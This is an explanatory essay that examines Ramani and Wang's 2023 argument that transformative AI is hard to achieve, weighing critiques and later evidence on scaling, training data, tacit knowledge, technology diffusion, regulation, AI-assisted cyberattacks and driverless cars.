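# Arjun Ramani on slow diffusion, tacit knowledge and limits on AI progress

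## What Ramani and Wang argued in 2023

Economists disagree about whether artificial intelligence will raise growth about as much as electricity and computers did, or far more. Those who expect far more usually argue that AI could do almost any work, including the research that produces new technology, so growth would feed on itself. Arjun Ramani and Zhengdong Wang argued against that expectation in *Why transformative artificial intelligence is really, really hard to achieve*, an essay published on 26 June 2023 in The Gradient, an online magazine about AI. Ramani was then The Economist's global business and economics correspondent, and Wang was a research engineer at Google DeepMind. Ramani later began a PhD in economics at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, where he studies technological change and innovation, according to PD Soros' fellowship profile, *About Arjun Ramani*.

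Ramani and Wang credit most of the essay's arguments to other people and claim only to have combined them into a single case. They expect AI to raise productivity and change habits as the internet did, and they would find an effect as large as the steam engine's exciting. They doubt that AI will make growth accelerate beyond anything earlier inventions achieved, but they do not rule it out.

### The definition and the 3% baseline

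Ramani and Wang define transformative AI by its observed economic effect, which must push growth per person in the richest economies well above its historical ceiling. Many other accounts start from ability and require a system at least as good as people at every economically valuable task. Ramani and Wang object that testing for this requires a list of tasks, which may leave out work that matters, including work that nobody has yet noticed. A model could then pass every test without raising output per worker. They argue that productivity growth captures, almost by definition, whether a technology does useful work efficiently. Anton Korinek, who heads Anthropic's research on the economics of transformative AI, similarly said in Michigan Public's *A new Anthropic model seeks to test how AI could impact the U.S. economy* (2026) that an AI with amazing abilities has no economic impact if nobody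 uses it.

Trend growth in GDP (total output) per person has never exceeded about 3% a year in the world's frontier economy, meaning the most technologically advanced country of the day. That remained true through the arrival of mechanised farming, steam engines, electricity, modern medicine, computers and the internet. Ramani and Wang start from this record and say that only strong evidence should lead anyone to expect something hugely different. Holden Karnofsky, who takes the prospect of transformative AI this century seriously, accepts in Cold Takes' *Forecasting transformative AI* that demanding very good arguments for it is a reasonable first reaction.

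How much the baseline proves depends on the stretch of history one looks at. Ramani and Wang note that growth was once close to zero, so a long enough record contains at least one great acceleration. Aaron Scher raised this in a detailed early criticism, posted under Mathers's *Interesting shallow round-up of reasons to be skeptical* (2023), which reposted the essay on the EA Forum, a discussion site of the effective altruism movement. He added that the AI researcher Paul Christiano had framed roughly the same data quite differently in *Hyperbolic Growth*. The essay also draws on bond markets to support its caution. People who foresee great wealth or great danger have less reason to save, which should raise real interest rates in advance, and Chow, Halperin and Mazlish found in 2023 that rates on 10-, 30- and 50-year horizons were low. Those rates are evidence of what investors believed in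 2023, and so only indirect evidence about AI.

In *Economic Scenarios for Transformative AI*, Korinek, Jones and colleagues (2026) model the US economy up to 2030 under three sets of assumptions. They attach no probabilities to the scenarios and do not offer them as predictions.

| Scenario | Tasks within AI's reach by 2030 | Share of that work done with AI | GDP growth, year to 2030 | GDP compared with no AI |
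|---|---|---|---|---|
| No AI | – | – | 2.0% | – |
| Modest | 20% | 20% | 2.4% | +1.6% |
| Substantial | 30% | 40% | 5.4% | +8.3% |
| Extreme | 50% | 60% | 15.4% | +32.4% |

These rates are not quite comparable with the 3% ceiling. They describe total GDP, so growth per person would be somewhat lower, and they cover a single year, whereas Ramani and Wang's baseline is a trend. (US GDP grew by 4.7% in 1999 without permanently raising the trend.) Allowing for these differences, the modest scenario fits the historical pattern, and the substantial one would break it if it lasted. The extreme one, if sustained, would double income per person every five years, compared with every 35 years over the past century. Coyle (2026), in *Why we won't live in an 'AI economy'*, likens the extreme rate to China's long boom, though China's average was nearer 10%. Anthropic's *What will our economic future look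 like?* reports that some economists who reviewed the model for Anthropic considered the extreme case a thought experiment, while others thought the modest case already understated the data.

### Bottlenecks

The essay's central premise comes from William Baumol, an economist who noted in the 1960s that when productivity grows unevenly, the weakest sector can hold back the whole economy. Ramani and Wang illustrate it with an economy that produces only think-pieces and buildings. AI speeds up the writing but not the construction. Think-pieces become cheap and plentiful, but they are a poor substitute for buildings, so people spend a growing share of their money on buildings. A hundredfold gain in writing speed may therefore only double the size of the economy. Research has similar bottlenecks. If a scientific result requires both summarising papers and pipetting fluids into test tubes, a machine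 that writes the summaries doesn't speed up the pipetting, which still limits how quickly new results appear.

Without this premise the essay would be a collection of separate doubts, and an optimist could answer them one at a time. With it, the doubts combine. If each hurdle guards something that rapid growth requires, then clearing four of five leaves growth limited by the fifth. The essay's hurdles come down to these:

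- Progress in AI itself may stall, because computing power becomes too expensive, data run short or open research problems stay open.
- Much human knowledge is tacit, meaning that people use it but cannot fully put it into words, or else nobody has written it down.
- Technologies spread slowly after their invention, and countries differ greatly in how intensively they use them.
- Law, politics and people with something to lose keep new technology out of sectors such as housing and healthcare, where growth most needs it.
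- People may value some goods and services because other people provide them, and machines cannot supply that.

However, the argument depends on how much bottlenecks slow growth, not only on whether they exist. The model behind Anthropic's scenarios includes bottlenecks. Korinek and colleagues set the elasticity of substitution between tasks, which measures how readily one task replaces another as relative prices change, at 0.5. At any value below 1, whatever becomes cheaper takes a smaller share of spending, as think-pieces do in the example. Physical tasks also hold back research in the model, so even in the extreme scenario AI adds only 0.6% to the stock of ideas by 2030. Growth still reaches 15.4%. This result rests on assumptions about what AI will be able to do and how widely people will use it, both of which Ramani and Wang doubt. But it shows that one can fully accept Baumol's premise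 and still get explosive growth.

### From "might exist" to "must all be cleared"

Scher mainly objected to how the essay combines its hurdles. In the thread under Mathers's post, he called it a motte and bailey, which means arguing for a bold claim but retreating to a modest one when challenged. The modest claim here is that these hurdles might exist and nobody has enough evidence to dismiss them, while the bold one is that each hurdle blocks transformative AI in the short term, so all of them must be overcome first. Scher supposed that Ramani and Wang had not intended the shift, but he thought their evidence was too weak to support the bold claim.

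His view has a basis in the text. Ramani and Wang say that we may not need to solve some or even all of the open technical problems. But in their conclusion they say that solving a subset of the hurdles may not be enough and that solving them all is "a combinatorially harder problem". That supports their case only if most of the hurdles are necessary.

Wang replied the same day. He accepted that the hurdles may overlap, but argued that under the Baumol framework any valid hurdle could hold back transformative growth on its own, unless it is known to be the same problem as another. He added that promising inventions had fallen short in the past because they could not clear every obstacle. He applied the same logic to human supervision of AI, arguing that cutting the number of people involved from many to one matters less than cutting it from one to none.

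This supports the step from "valid" to "sufficient to block", but it does not establish that the hurdles are valid. It also supports only the modest claim that a hurdle could block growth, which may be enough for Ramani and Wang's stated purpose of tempering expectations. A reader who starts from the 3% record and wants strong evidence before abandoning it has good reason to keep it while several serious doubts remain open. The argument is much less persuasive to someone who rejects that starting point.

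A defender of the bold claim would also have to show that each hurdle remains and cannot be bypassed, and then estimate the chance of clearing each one given that the others have been cleared. Suppose there are five hurdles, each with an 80% chance of being cleared by some date. If they are independent, the chance of clearing all five is 0.8 to the fifth power, or about 33%. If a single breakthrough would clear them all, the chance is 80%. The overlap that Wang conceded therefore makes a large difference. Optimists also rely on it in the reply that Ramani and Wang say they heard most often, that AI will soon automate AI research and the resulting intelligence will solve the rest.

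Allyn-Feuer and Sanders (2023), in *Transformative AGI by 2043 is <1% likely*, did put numbers on an argument of this form. They break the outcome into necessary steps and estimate the joint probability of all of them at less than 1%. Ramani and Wang cite the paper, but its estimate does not apply to their question because it is for AI that can perform nearly all valuable tasks at human cost or less. Growth might pass 3% well before that. The method is also known to make almost any event look improbable if it is split into enough steps, including events that later happened, and it easily leaves out other routes to the same outcome.

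The bold claim also depends on how slowly the gains come, which the essay does not estimate. In the think-piece example, the economy still doubles. At 3% annual growth, that takes about 23 years. If AI doubled the economy in ten years, growth would be roughly 7% a year, far above the ceiling, even with the construction bottleneck fully in place.

### The conclusion about risk

Ramani and Wang also argue that an AI would have to clear the same hurdles to become an autonomous, uncontrollable threat to human existence as it would to transform the economy. They conclude that the most pressing harms are those that already exist or are likely soon, such as bias and misuse.

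The inference is fair for the technical hurdles. If progress stalls, or if models cannot acquire what experts know, AI systems will lack abilities they would need to be dangerous as well as those they would need to be useful. Scher granted much of this in his comment under Mathers's post, where he thought it likely that an AI able to threaten human existence would also be *capable* of transforming the economy. He disagreed with Ramani and Wang about the social and economic hurdles. His example was bioterrorism, which does not require anyone to create economic growth first. Terrorists do not need a regulator's approval, and a public preference for human teachers and nurses does not protect people from a pathogen. The essay's definition obscures this difference because it counts AI as transformative only once growth appears. A system that the law keeps out of most of the economy would not meet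 that definition, however much harm it could do.

Computer crime is now a smaller-scale example. On 24 November 2026, the UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) said it had seen "a marked rise" since September in cyberattacks that use AI (Martin, 2026, *UK cyber agency seeing 'marked rise' in AI-driven attacks*). The attackers run "agentic offensive frameworks", software that directs AI models through an attack. Developers originally designed these frameworks for red teaming, in which an organisation has its own defences attacked as a test. The attackers pair them with cheap open models or with model access from illegal resellers. The NCSC found that these tools work faster than unaided human attackers, search exhaustively and cost little to run at scale. None of the weaknesses they exploit is new, and standard good practice would prevent nearly everything the agency has seen.

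Ramani and Wang list slow adoption as a brake on growth. In cybersecurity it helps attackers, because the organisations most at risk are those that have not put basic protections in place. David Chismon, a chief technology officer at the NCSC, has also warned that AI will probably help attackers more than defenders in the short term, because autonomous defences are not yet mature enough to rely on. Meanwhile, the economy looks much as it did, and Korinek and colleagues describe AI's effects on the labour market so far as relatively muted.

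The attacks support Scher's point about sequence, since the harm has come before any economic transformation. They are also a case of misuse, which Ramani and Wang had already listed among the most pressing dangers, and they come nowhere near threatening human existence. The kind of catastrophe Scher had in mind could likewise happen despite slow adoption and regulation, but only if AI first gained abilities that the technical hurdles may keep it from reaching.

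## Limits to scaling, and knowledge that is not in the data

Two of the hurdles are technical: AI progress may stall, and models may lack knowledge that is missing from their training data.

### Early success and the first-step fallacy

Ramani and Wang take their historical case for a stall from the computer scientist Melanie Mitchell. *Why AI is Harder Than We Think* (Mitchell, 2021) describes a cycle of "springs" and "winters". In 1960 Herbert Simon, one of the field's founders, predicted that within twenty years machines would do any work a man can do. Government reviews in Britain and America turned sharply negative in the early 1970s, and funding fell. Funding returned in the 1980s for expert systems, programs built from rules that specialists write. These often failed in unfamiliar situations because the specialists relied on common sense they had not put into the rules, and a second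 winter followed.

Mitchell blames part of this on what the philosopher Hubert Dreyfus called the first-step fallacy. People see a machine do something impressive in a narrow area and assume the whole field has moved closer to general intelligence. Ramani and Wang quote Dreyfus's brother Stuart, who compared this to claiming that the first monkey to climb a tree was making progress towards a moon landing.

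The history is a good reason to distrust extrapolation, but it doesn't show which successes are dead ends. In mid-2021, Mitchell listed conversational companions, along with self-driving cars and housekeeping robots, among the long-promised technologies that had proved much harder than expected, but OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022. The fallacy also concerns general intelligence, whereas Ramani and Wang define transformative AI by economic growth. A system could be far from general intelligence and still raise growth a great deal, unless the abilities it lacks are bottlenecks.

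### Compute, data and robots

Ramani and Wang also wrote in The Gradient that another tenfold rise in computing power would require hundreds of billions of dollars more in hardware, and quoted SemiAnalysis, a firm that studies the chip industry, as calling this impractical. In the thread under Mathers's post, Aaron Scher called the figure "straightforwardly false". At the time, the computing for the biggest training runs cost tens of millions of dollars. He noted that SemiAnalysis's own table gave $28 billion for a run more than a hundred times larger than any publicly known. Wang answered that the higher figure assumed training in three months instead of two years. Another commenter, Erich Grunewald, added that it also assumed an ageing chip, while the computing power a dollar buys was doubling about every two years.

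Scher was right. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI trends, estimates that the largest known training run, for the model Grok 4, used about 5 × 10²⁶ arithmetic operations, some 24 times the estimate for GPT-4 that Scher quoted in 2023. Scaling down the $28 billion entry in proportion gives a cost of roughly $1 billion for such a run. Epoch AI also finds that the computing power used to train leading language models has grown about fivefold a year since 2020, or tenfold about every 17 months.

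Wang did not want to argue over the exact scale at which spending becomes infeasible, because even a further hundredfold increase would need regular scientific breakthroughs and might not bring abilities that look like magic beside those of 2023. This claim about the effects of scaling is harder to settle, since larger training runs and better methods have arrived together. AI's abilities have certainly grown. Jason Furman, who chaired the White House Council of Economic Advisers under Barack Obama, built a program that turns a short prompt into an economics paper in two to ten hours. In *AI Could Do My First Job. Not My Last*, Furman (2026) calls AI's papers decent and says that they need almost no human input. He also thinks AI threatens mathematicians more than scholars in many other disciplines, and he links to a report on how AI is solving the Erdős problems, a famous collection of open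 mathematical questions.

The warning about data has held up better, partly because Ramani and Wang hedged it. They cited *Will we run out of data?* (Villalobos, Ho and colleagues, 2022) and wrote that high-quality text *may* run out by 2026. The 2024 version of that paper puts the stock of public human text at around 300 trillion tokens (the word fragments that models read), after adjusting for quality and repetition. If trends continue, developers will be training on all of it between 2026 and 2032, or sooner if they train models on unusually large amounts of text for their size. Using all the text would not by itself halt progress. Villalobos and colleagues suggest that developers could generate synthetic data, borrow from fields where data are plentiful, or learn more from each example.

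Ramani and Wang considered synthetic data, which is training material produced by AI models, far from a complete solution. Scher was more hopeful and pointed to several projects in which models had replaced human writers or raters, including Constitutional AI, an Anthropic method that trains a model partly on feedback from AI. Wang replied that nobody expects repeating the same example to improve a dataset, and that a model's output only imitates the people who wrote the original text. If developers knew exactly what made human data good, he argued, they would not keep hiring contractors to write more of it. Data Stewards' *AI summer data winter*, a commentary on the AI Index 2026, an annual survey of the field, partly supports him. It reports that training on synthetic data *alone* still works only in narrower or smaller-scale settings. But developers can mix synthetic and human data, which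 may be enough to make the supply of human data last longer. Mathematics also offers a way round Wang's objection. Whether a proof is correct does not depend on who wrote it, so developers can keep the correct answers a model produces and discard the rest. Wang himself had observed that AI does well where someone can measure success.

Ramani and Wang said that robots' fine motor control lagged far behind language, and that machines still could not do "easy" tasks such as tying shoelaces. They thought growth was very unlikely to accelerate greatly unless AI could handle physical objects, since housing, healthcare, manufacturing and transport all involve physical work. Mitchell cites the roboticist Hans Moravec's explanation that people find perception and movement effortless, and underrate their difficulty, because these skills evolved over a billion years, while deliberate reasoning is recent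 and comparatively easy to reproduce.

If Moravec is right, AI solving open problems in mathematics is weak evidence about when a robot will be able to plumb a bathroom. The robot hurdle would then be fairly independent of the language hurdle, which lowers the chance of clearing both by a given date. But growth may not need robots as much as Ramani and Wang suppose. In Korinek and colleagues' extreme scenario, growth is explosive even though physical tasks still hold back research.

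### Automating AI research

Optimists reply that if AI soon automates AI research, these separate checks may be unnecessary, because the resulting intelligence could find substitutes for data and learn to control robots. Ramani and Wang answer that many of the hurdles they describe also impede the automation of AI research. To build an intelligence that can solve everything else, they write, we may first have to solve "that same everything else". They add that highly intelligent machines would not be enough to automate all research and development, let alone the whole economy.

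This answer is too broad. Much AI research consists of writing code, running experiments and reading results, all on computers. It does not require a robot that can tie shoelaces or a public willing to accept machines as nurses. The hurdles that still apply are the supply of computing power for experiments and experienced researchers' judgement about which experiments to run. Wang stressed the second in his exchange with Scher. He argued that a well-defined benchmark is a good sign that AI will beat it, but that for really powerful AI "we don't know what we want", so progress still depends on human breakthroughs at a human pace.

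Partial automation could still matter a great deal. If people must do a share *s* of the work at their old speed and machines do the rest instantly, research becomes at most 1/*s* times as fast. Furman's estimate for the Council, where he used to work, gives a rough idea of *s* in policy economics. He believes about ten people with AI could now do most of what its staff of 35 did between 2013 and 2017. Those ten would attend meetings, test ideas on other economists and persuade officials. If he is right, each person would be about 3.5 times as productive. This is one man's estimate, and many of his friends and former colleagues reacted badly to an earlier version of it.

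Ramani and Wang quote the economist Matt Clancy, who is right that a one-time gain of that size would not produce endless acceleration. But at 3.5 times the usual speed, ten years of AI research would take less than three. Several of the technical hurdles are research problems, so faster research would solve them sooner even if people stayed involved. Ramani and Wang's answer is a stronger argument against an intelligence explosion than against the more modest prospect that AI helps clear the hurdles early.

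### Three kinds of missing knowledge

The judgement that researchers acquire through long practice is an example of the other technical hurdle. Ramani and Wang write that a big share of human knowledge is "tacit, unrecorded, and diffuse", but then treat these three properties almost as one. AI developers would have to deal with each differently.

The philosopher Michael Polanyi was describing tacit knowledge in the strict sense when he argued that "we can know more than we can tell". Ramani and Wang give the examples of a master chef and the basketball player LeBron James. They borrow another from the writer Dan Wang, who calls this kind of knowledge process knowledge. In his example, a person with a well-equipped kitchen and an extremely detailed recipe probably still won't cook a great dish without some cooking experience.

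Dispersed knowledge may be easy to state, but no one person has all of it. A shopkeeper knows what sold out this morning, and a driver knows which road is closed. Many such facts are out of date by the time anyone has collected them. The economist Friedrich Hayek argued that imagining all of a society's knowledge in a single mind assumes away the problem of how to use knowledge that is spread among many people.

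Unrecorded knowledge is what an expert could write down but has not. Ramani and Wang say they were constantly surprised in their own jobs by how many questions had no good answer online or in books, even though some expert had a solid one. Scher wondered whether the answers were often just hard to find, in which case a language model with a search engine might soon be as useful as a panel of experts. Wang replied that search finds only what somebody has recorded, and that experts are "busy being experts". Experts may also become more secretive if they expect an AI company to absorb whatever they publish.

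More training on public text does little for any of these three kinds of knowledge. A developer can pay experts to write down what they know, as AI companies already do. Ramani and Wang cite a report in The Verge that an engineer bought examples of Socratic dialogues for up to $300 each. A chef's touch can't be written down, but a machine might acquire it from demonstrations or practice. To use dispersed facts, any model, however capable, needs a live connection to the people and places that produce them. Hayek's point is therefore the best support for another of Ramani and Wang's suggestions, that there are diminishing returns to "pure, centralized, cerebral intelligence".

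### Why AI might have to learn on the job

Ilya Sutskever, a co-founder of OpenAI, had suggested that a model could surpass human performance if asked what a person of great insight, wisdom and capability would do. Ramani and Wang doubt that this will work straight away in many important settings, because the knowledge such a person would use is not in the model's training data. Developers may therefore need to deploy AI in the real world so that it can learn by doing. It would make mistakes as it learned, and Ramani and Wang find it hard to imagine anyone letting a machine learn this way to run a multinational firm or teach a child to swim, so progress would be slowest in work where mistakes do the most harm.

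Each step is plausible, but there are ways round them. A learner can acquire a skill by studying records of other people at work, as well as by trial and error. People also learn dangerous jobs without being left alone to fail. A trainee surgeon watches, then assists, then operates under supervision, and an AI system could likewise begin by making suggestions that a person accepts or rejects. Learning under supervision takes time and skilled labour, so Ramani and Wang have a reason to expect delay, but not exclusion. The delay may be shorter than for people, because a developer can copy what one system has learned to every other, whereas each new surgeon has to start again.

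### Private knowledge in India

Ramani later applied the argument to whole societies. He spent his last year at The Economist reporting from India, and in *Dispatches from India* he suspects that AI will spread more slowly in more "illegible" societies, meaning those where less of life has been recorded. Most economic activity in India takes place in small unregistered firms, and he calls many official statistics educated guesswork. If a business has no internal documents or past data, an AI model has nothing to look up. Ramani thinks the deeper problem is that many facts people need to get things done exist only in the heads of information brokers, who make a living by keeping them private.

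Ramani met one such broker in a small town in Uttar Pradesh, in northern India. The man was young and persistent, spoke English, and helped less sophisticated townspeople get government services and permits. "All have my number, and I have all numbers," he told Ramani between calls from residents and officials. Ramani concludes that private information protects humans from competition with AI.

The broker example adds a motive for withholding knowledge to the 2023 argument. A busy expert might record what she knows if someone paid her for an afternoon, but a broker who did so would give away his source of income, and he would want a price that reflects the loss. Clients also pay him partly because officials answer his calls, and a copy of his address book would not give a buyer the same access.

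Ramani offers this as a suspicion and supports it with what he saw, without comparing how fast AI spread in different places. His essay also contains a reason to doubt it. Nearly every Indian now has a mobile phone and a bank account, so the central government can pay most welfare directly to recipients, and lower-level officials can no longer skim it. The government bypassed those officials without having to learn how they worked. AI could spread the same way where a state or large company can replace a personal arrangement with a digital one, though permits that depend on an official's discretion look harder to handle this way than cash payments.

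### Copying skill from examples

The most serious objection to the argument from tacit knowledge is that modern AI can learn skills nobody has ever described. Unlike expert systems, which needed someone to state the rules, neural networks infer patterns from examples. Economists have tested this objection in customer support.

Brynjolfsson, Li and Raymond (2025), in *Generative AI at Work*, studied 5,172 support agents, most of them in the Philippines, who answered small businesses' technical questions by text chat at a large American software company. A supplier had trained an assistant, built on a version of OpenAI's GPT, on the company's past conversations. The training data included how each conversation turned out and whether the agent was a top performer. The assistant suggested replies that agents could use, edit or ignore. The company introduced it gradually, mostly in the autumn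 and winter of 2020–21, so the researchers could compare agents who had access with those who did not, while controlling for lasting differences between agents.

Access to the tool raised the number of problems an agent solved per hour by 15% on average, and by about 30% for less skilled and less experienced agents. Agents with the tool and two months in the job did as well as agents without it who had more than six months. The best agents gained little speed, and the quality of their conversations fell slightly. Brynjolfsson, Li and Raymond also found that weaker agents began to write more like strong ones. During software outages, when no suggestions appeared, agents still did better than they had before getting the tool, so they had evidently learned from using it.

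These results bear on tacit knowledge, because good agents know when to ask another question and how to calm an angry customer, but few could write a manual for it. The assistant passed on some of that ability without anyone putting it into words, which is a counterexample to the claim that a machine must practise in the world to acquire such skill. But conditions were unusually favourable. The job took place entirely in writing, the company kept the record, and somebody had marked which conversations went well. Swimming lessons, for example, have no comparable archive. The study also provides no evidence that the assistant surpassed the best agents, and it does not address facts that are scattered or that their owners conceal.

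*Generative AI in Action* (2026) reports on a later field experiment at the Chinese company Alibaba, in which an AI assistant improved how agents dealt with customers but not how often they resolved the underlying problem. It also disrupted the work of top performers. This suggests a further limit, since an assistant may copy an expert's manner with customers more easily than her ability to diagnose their problems.

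### Codified and tacit knowledge at work

Evidence from the wider labour market is more favourable to Ramani and Wang. In *Canaries in the Coal Mine?*, Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen (2025) use records from the payroll company ADP that cover millions of American workers. Their August 2026 revision extends the data to June 2026. They find no economy-wide displacement. However, employment among workers aged 22 to 25 in occupations highly exposed to AI is 19% lower than it would be if it had kept pace with employment among their peers in less exposed occupations. Experienced workers show no comparable gap.

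The revision also sorts jobs by the knowledge they use. In a summary, *No Widespread Displacement, but the AI Employment Gap for Young Workers* (2026), Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen report that employment has fallen among young workers in occupations that rely heavily on codified knowledge, the kind found in textbooks and written procedures, while employment has risen among experienced workers in occupations that rely more on knowledge from practice and mentoring. One would expect this if AI reproduces written knowledge well and other knowledge poorly. They stress that the patterns are descriptive. The gaps shrink once they account for education, some of the trends began before generative AI was widely used, and the gaps are larger in the payroll sample than in national surveys.

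Levy Yeyati, Judzik and Barbiero (2026), in *Practice Makes Perfect*, find a related pattern in pay. They compare the quarter of American occupations most exposed to AI with the least exposed quarter, before and after the release of ChatGPT. Before the release, an extra year of schooling went with about 7.5% higher pay in the exposed occupations. That premium then fell by roughly half a percentage point relative to the least exposed group. The premium for an extra year of experience rose by about a quarter of a point for people three years into their careers, did not change at fifteen years, and fell slightly at twenty-five. They interpret this to mean that practical judgement becomes more valuable when written knowledge is easy to get, while some older workers' experience is in methods that AI is replacing.

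Both studies use "tacit" more broadly than Polanyi did. An experienced worker has skills she cannot describe, but also answers she never recorded and up-to-date knowledge of her clients and colleagues, and neither dataset can separate these. The wage results are also hard to reconcile with the customer-support study, in which AI let newcomers catch up with agents who had months more practice. That should make early experience less valuable. One possible explanation is that most jobs have no complete, graded record of how the best people do them, so AI cannot pass their skill to beginners, who still have to acquire it slowly.

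The payroll gap comes mainly from employers hiring fewer young people, and Furman thinks AI could easily do 95% of his first job at the Council, the job he credits with making him who he is. If employers stop training juniors, they will eventually have fewer people with the knowledge that AI lacks. Brynjolfsson, Li and Raymond saw a similar danger for the models. The best support agents increasingly followed the assistant's suggestions, even though this slightly lowered the quality of their work. With fewer original replies to learn from, later versions of the assistant may be worse at solving new problems.

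## Slow adoption, regulation and resistance

An AI system that cleared every technical hurdle would raise growth only if people put it to work. Ramani and Wang's social and economic argument in The Gradient starts from this point and runs in four steps:

1. A new technology raises growth only when people use it widely and intensively.
2. Such use requires institutions that permit the technology, reward people for adopting it and allow them to reorganise their work around it.
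3. Institutions often delay a technology for decades, and sometimes they block it altogether.
4. Housing, energy, transport and health care hold growth back today, and law and politics restrict new technology there more than almost anywhere else. Together they make up over a third of American GDP.

They conclude that AI may fail to automate the sectors that most need it, leaving them as bottlenecks. They quote the investor Marc Andreessen, who goes further and argues that AI is "already illegal for most of the economy" because so much technology is already illegal there.

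Andreessen exaggerates, and the fourth step is also exaggerated, though less so. Rules usually apply to particular tasks. The law may require a doctor's signature on a prescription but leave the hospital free to automate its billing. So although the sectors that contain restrictions make up a third of GDP, the restricted work is a smaller share. The argument holds only if that smaller share is the bottleneck. In housing it plausibly is, since better construction methods do not help a builder who cannot get planning permission. AI may even make this worse. Callum Williams of The Economist, another of the essay's sources, points out that GPT-4 lets an opponent of development produce a 1,000-page objection in five minutes, which someone then has to answer.

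### Late arrival and weak use

The main statistical evidence for the first step comes from a study in economic history, Comin and Mestieri's *If Technology Has Arrived Everywhere, Why Has Income Diverged?* (2017). They traced 25 technologies across 139 countries, from the mechanised spindles of 1779 to the internet. For each country, they plotted the use of each technology over time, relative to the size of the economy. The curves have much the same shape everywhere but differ in position. A curve further to the right means the technology arrived later, and a lower curve means the country uses less of it in the long run, even after allowing for income.

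The delay before arrival averaged 42 years, ranging from 130 years for spindles to 6 for the internet. Non-Western countries used the technologies about 47% as intensively as Western ones. The trend lines that Comin and Mestieri fitted imply that the gap in arrival times shrank while the gap in use widened:

| Technology invented in | Delay in Western countries | Delay elsewhere | Intensity of use elsewhere (West = 100%) |
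|---|---|---|---|
| 1820 | about 37 years | about 79 years | about 55% |
| 1983 | about 11 years | about 14 years | about 24% |

Between 1820 and 2000, average income in Western countries rose from 1.9 to 7.2 times the average elsewhere. Comin and Mestieri attribute about 75% of this widening to differences in how technologies spread. The late arrival of technologies explains about half of the divergence that their model produces for the nineteenth century. In the twentieth century, arrival times converged, but incomes kept diverging because the gap in how intensively countries used technologies widened.

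The study is good evidence that a technology's arrival alone does not make a country rich. It is much weaker evidence about the richest economy, which is the one that matters for the 3% baseline. Comin and Mestieri measure how intensively countries use a technology relative to the Western average, so the Western figure cannot show a trend. Their method can show that farmers in a poor country use fewer tractors than American farmers, but not that American farmers use fewer than they profitably could.

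Comin and Mestieri's model allows for interest groups that obstruct a technology, but they take no position on how much those groups matter. Comin (2016), in *The Evolution of Technology Diffusion and the Great Divergence*, doubts that political institutions explain why intensity of use diverged between rich and poor countries, because their institutions grew more alike over the same century. He thinks knowledge is the most natural candidate, since companies learn to apply a new technology partly by having used its predecessors. That fits Ramani and Wang's argument about tacit knowledge better than their argument about regulation. It also suggests that the frontier economy should absorb AI more easily than other countries, because it has long experience with software.

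### Reactors, supersonic jets and train drivers

For rich countries, Ramani and Wang rely on individual cases, starting with nuclear power. In 1954, people dreamed it would make electricity "too cheap to meter". Its share of the world's primary energy has stagnated since the 1990s. Its share of electricity has fallen from about 17% in the mid-1990s to 9% in 2025, according to the World Nuclear Association's *Global highlights for 2025* (2026), even though output reached a record 2,702 terawatt-hours.

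Nuclear power still spreads where governments want it. Nine of the eleven reactors on which construction began in 2025 are in China, and the IEA's *Global Energy Review 2026* (2026) reports that 94% of those begun in the past decade use Chinese or Russian designs. A Chinese reactor that joined the grid in 2025 took 62 months to build, and an Indian one took 163. The World Nuclear Association links the shorter time to standard designs built in series. It also says that four of the seven reactors that shut down in 2025 closed because of political decisions.

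American regulators have begun to loosen their rules. *NRC Proposes Landmark Reactor Licensing Overhaul* (Patel, 2026) describes a 553-page proposal from the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC). *NRC Finalizes Rule Allowing Reactor Applicants to Use DOE, DOW Demonstration Data* (Patel, 2026) reports a final rule in October that lets companies reuse evidence from federal demonstration projects. The NRC has also issued its third construction permit of the year for an advanced reactor (NRC, 2026).

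Supersonic flight is a clearer case of prohibition. The United States banned it over land in 1973 after surveys found that the public worried about noise (Maharishi, 2026, *U.S. Paves Way for Supersonic Flight Over Land*). On 30 June 2026 the Federal Aviation Administration proposed noise standards that would end the ban (Revell, 2026, *'Lightning speed'*), and the administration wants a new noise threshold by mid-2027 (King, 2026, *Trump Administration Wants New Noise Threshold For Supersonic Planes By Mid-2027*). The ban protected people on land from sonic booms, but Concorde still flew across the Atlantic to New York until 2003. High running costs were a major reason supersonic travel stayed rare even where it was legal.

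In the third case, London Underground drivers earned nearly twice the national median, although the technology to replace them wholly or partly had existed for decades. Victoria line trains have run automatically between stations since 1968, but an operator has stayed in the cab.

Ramani saw something similar in India, where the Ahmedabad metro has automated entry gates but a salaried man stands beside them, takes each passenger's token and puts it in the slot. This reminds him of the economist Arthur Lewis, who in 1954 described countries with so much spare labour that an additional worker adds almost nothing to output. London's drivers are expensive and well organised, whereas labour in Ahmedabad is cheap. In both places the railway pays a wage it could perhaps avoid, but passengers still get most of the benefit of automation, so this kind of resistance reduces growth far less than a ban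 does.

Ramani is more worried about bureaucracy. He accepts that AI could ease shortages of experts such as doctors in poor countries, but he thinks the binding constraint there is a lack of determined people who can "barrel through bureaucracy", not a lack of information or intelligence. He expects AI to run into this constraint as the internet and online courses did. Both this forecast and his suspicion that AI will spread slowly where much of life goes unrecorded concern poorer countries, so they do little to show that American growth will stay below 3%.

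### Driverless cars

Forecasters have repeatedly expected driverless cars too early. Mitchell recalls that The Guardian told readers in a 2015 headline that they would become permanent backseat drivers from 2020. Allyn-Feuer and Sanders collected 31 forecasts of when self-driving would arrive, made between 1940 and 2023 by carmakers, technology executives, researchers and others. They judged 27 too optimistic and left the other four open. Elon Musk made eight of the 31. The list is not a random sample, and Allyn-Feuer and Sanders concede that some forecasts might count as correct if a pilot taxi service were enough.

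They give a technical explanation for the failures. Roads present many kinds of rare situations, and a car learns about them slowly and at great expense. AlphaZero, DeepMind's game-playing program, could play 44 million games in nine hours. By 2023, Waymo, Alphabet's driverless-car company, had been working on the problem for 14 years.

Waymo's cars give more than half a million rides a week, according to Fortune's *Waymo says its robotaxis crash far less than humans* (2026). Waymo found that its cars had 82% fewer injury crashes than comparable human drivers over more than 270 million driverless miles up to June 2026. Allyn-Feuer and Sanders had written that commercial success within the decade would not surprise them. Their long list of failures was evidence that the technology would be late, but it was a poor guide to whether it would come.

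On 11 November 2026, California barred Waymo from its freeways after several of the company's cars entered a construction closure and one tried to get around highway patrol cars that were holding back traffic. Waymo then paused freeway rides across the country, for the second time that year, but continued service on city streets. By the end of the month it had also issued two safety recalls, one of which still had no fix, as Carscoops reported in *Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day* (2026).

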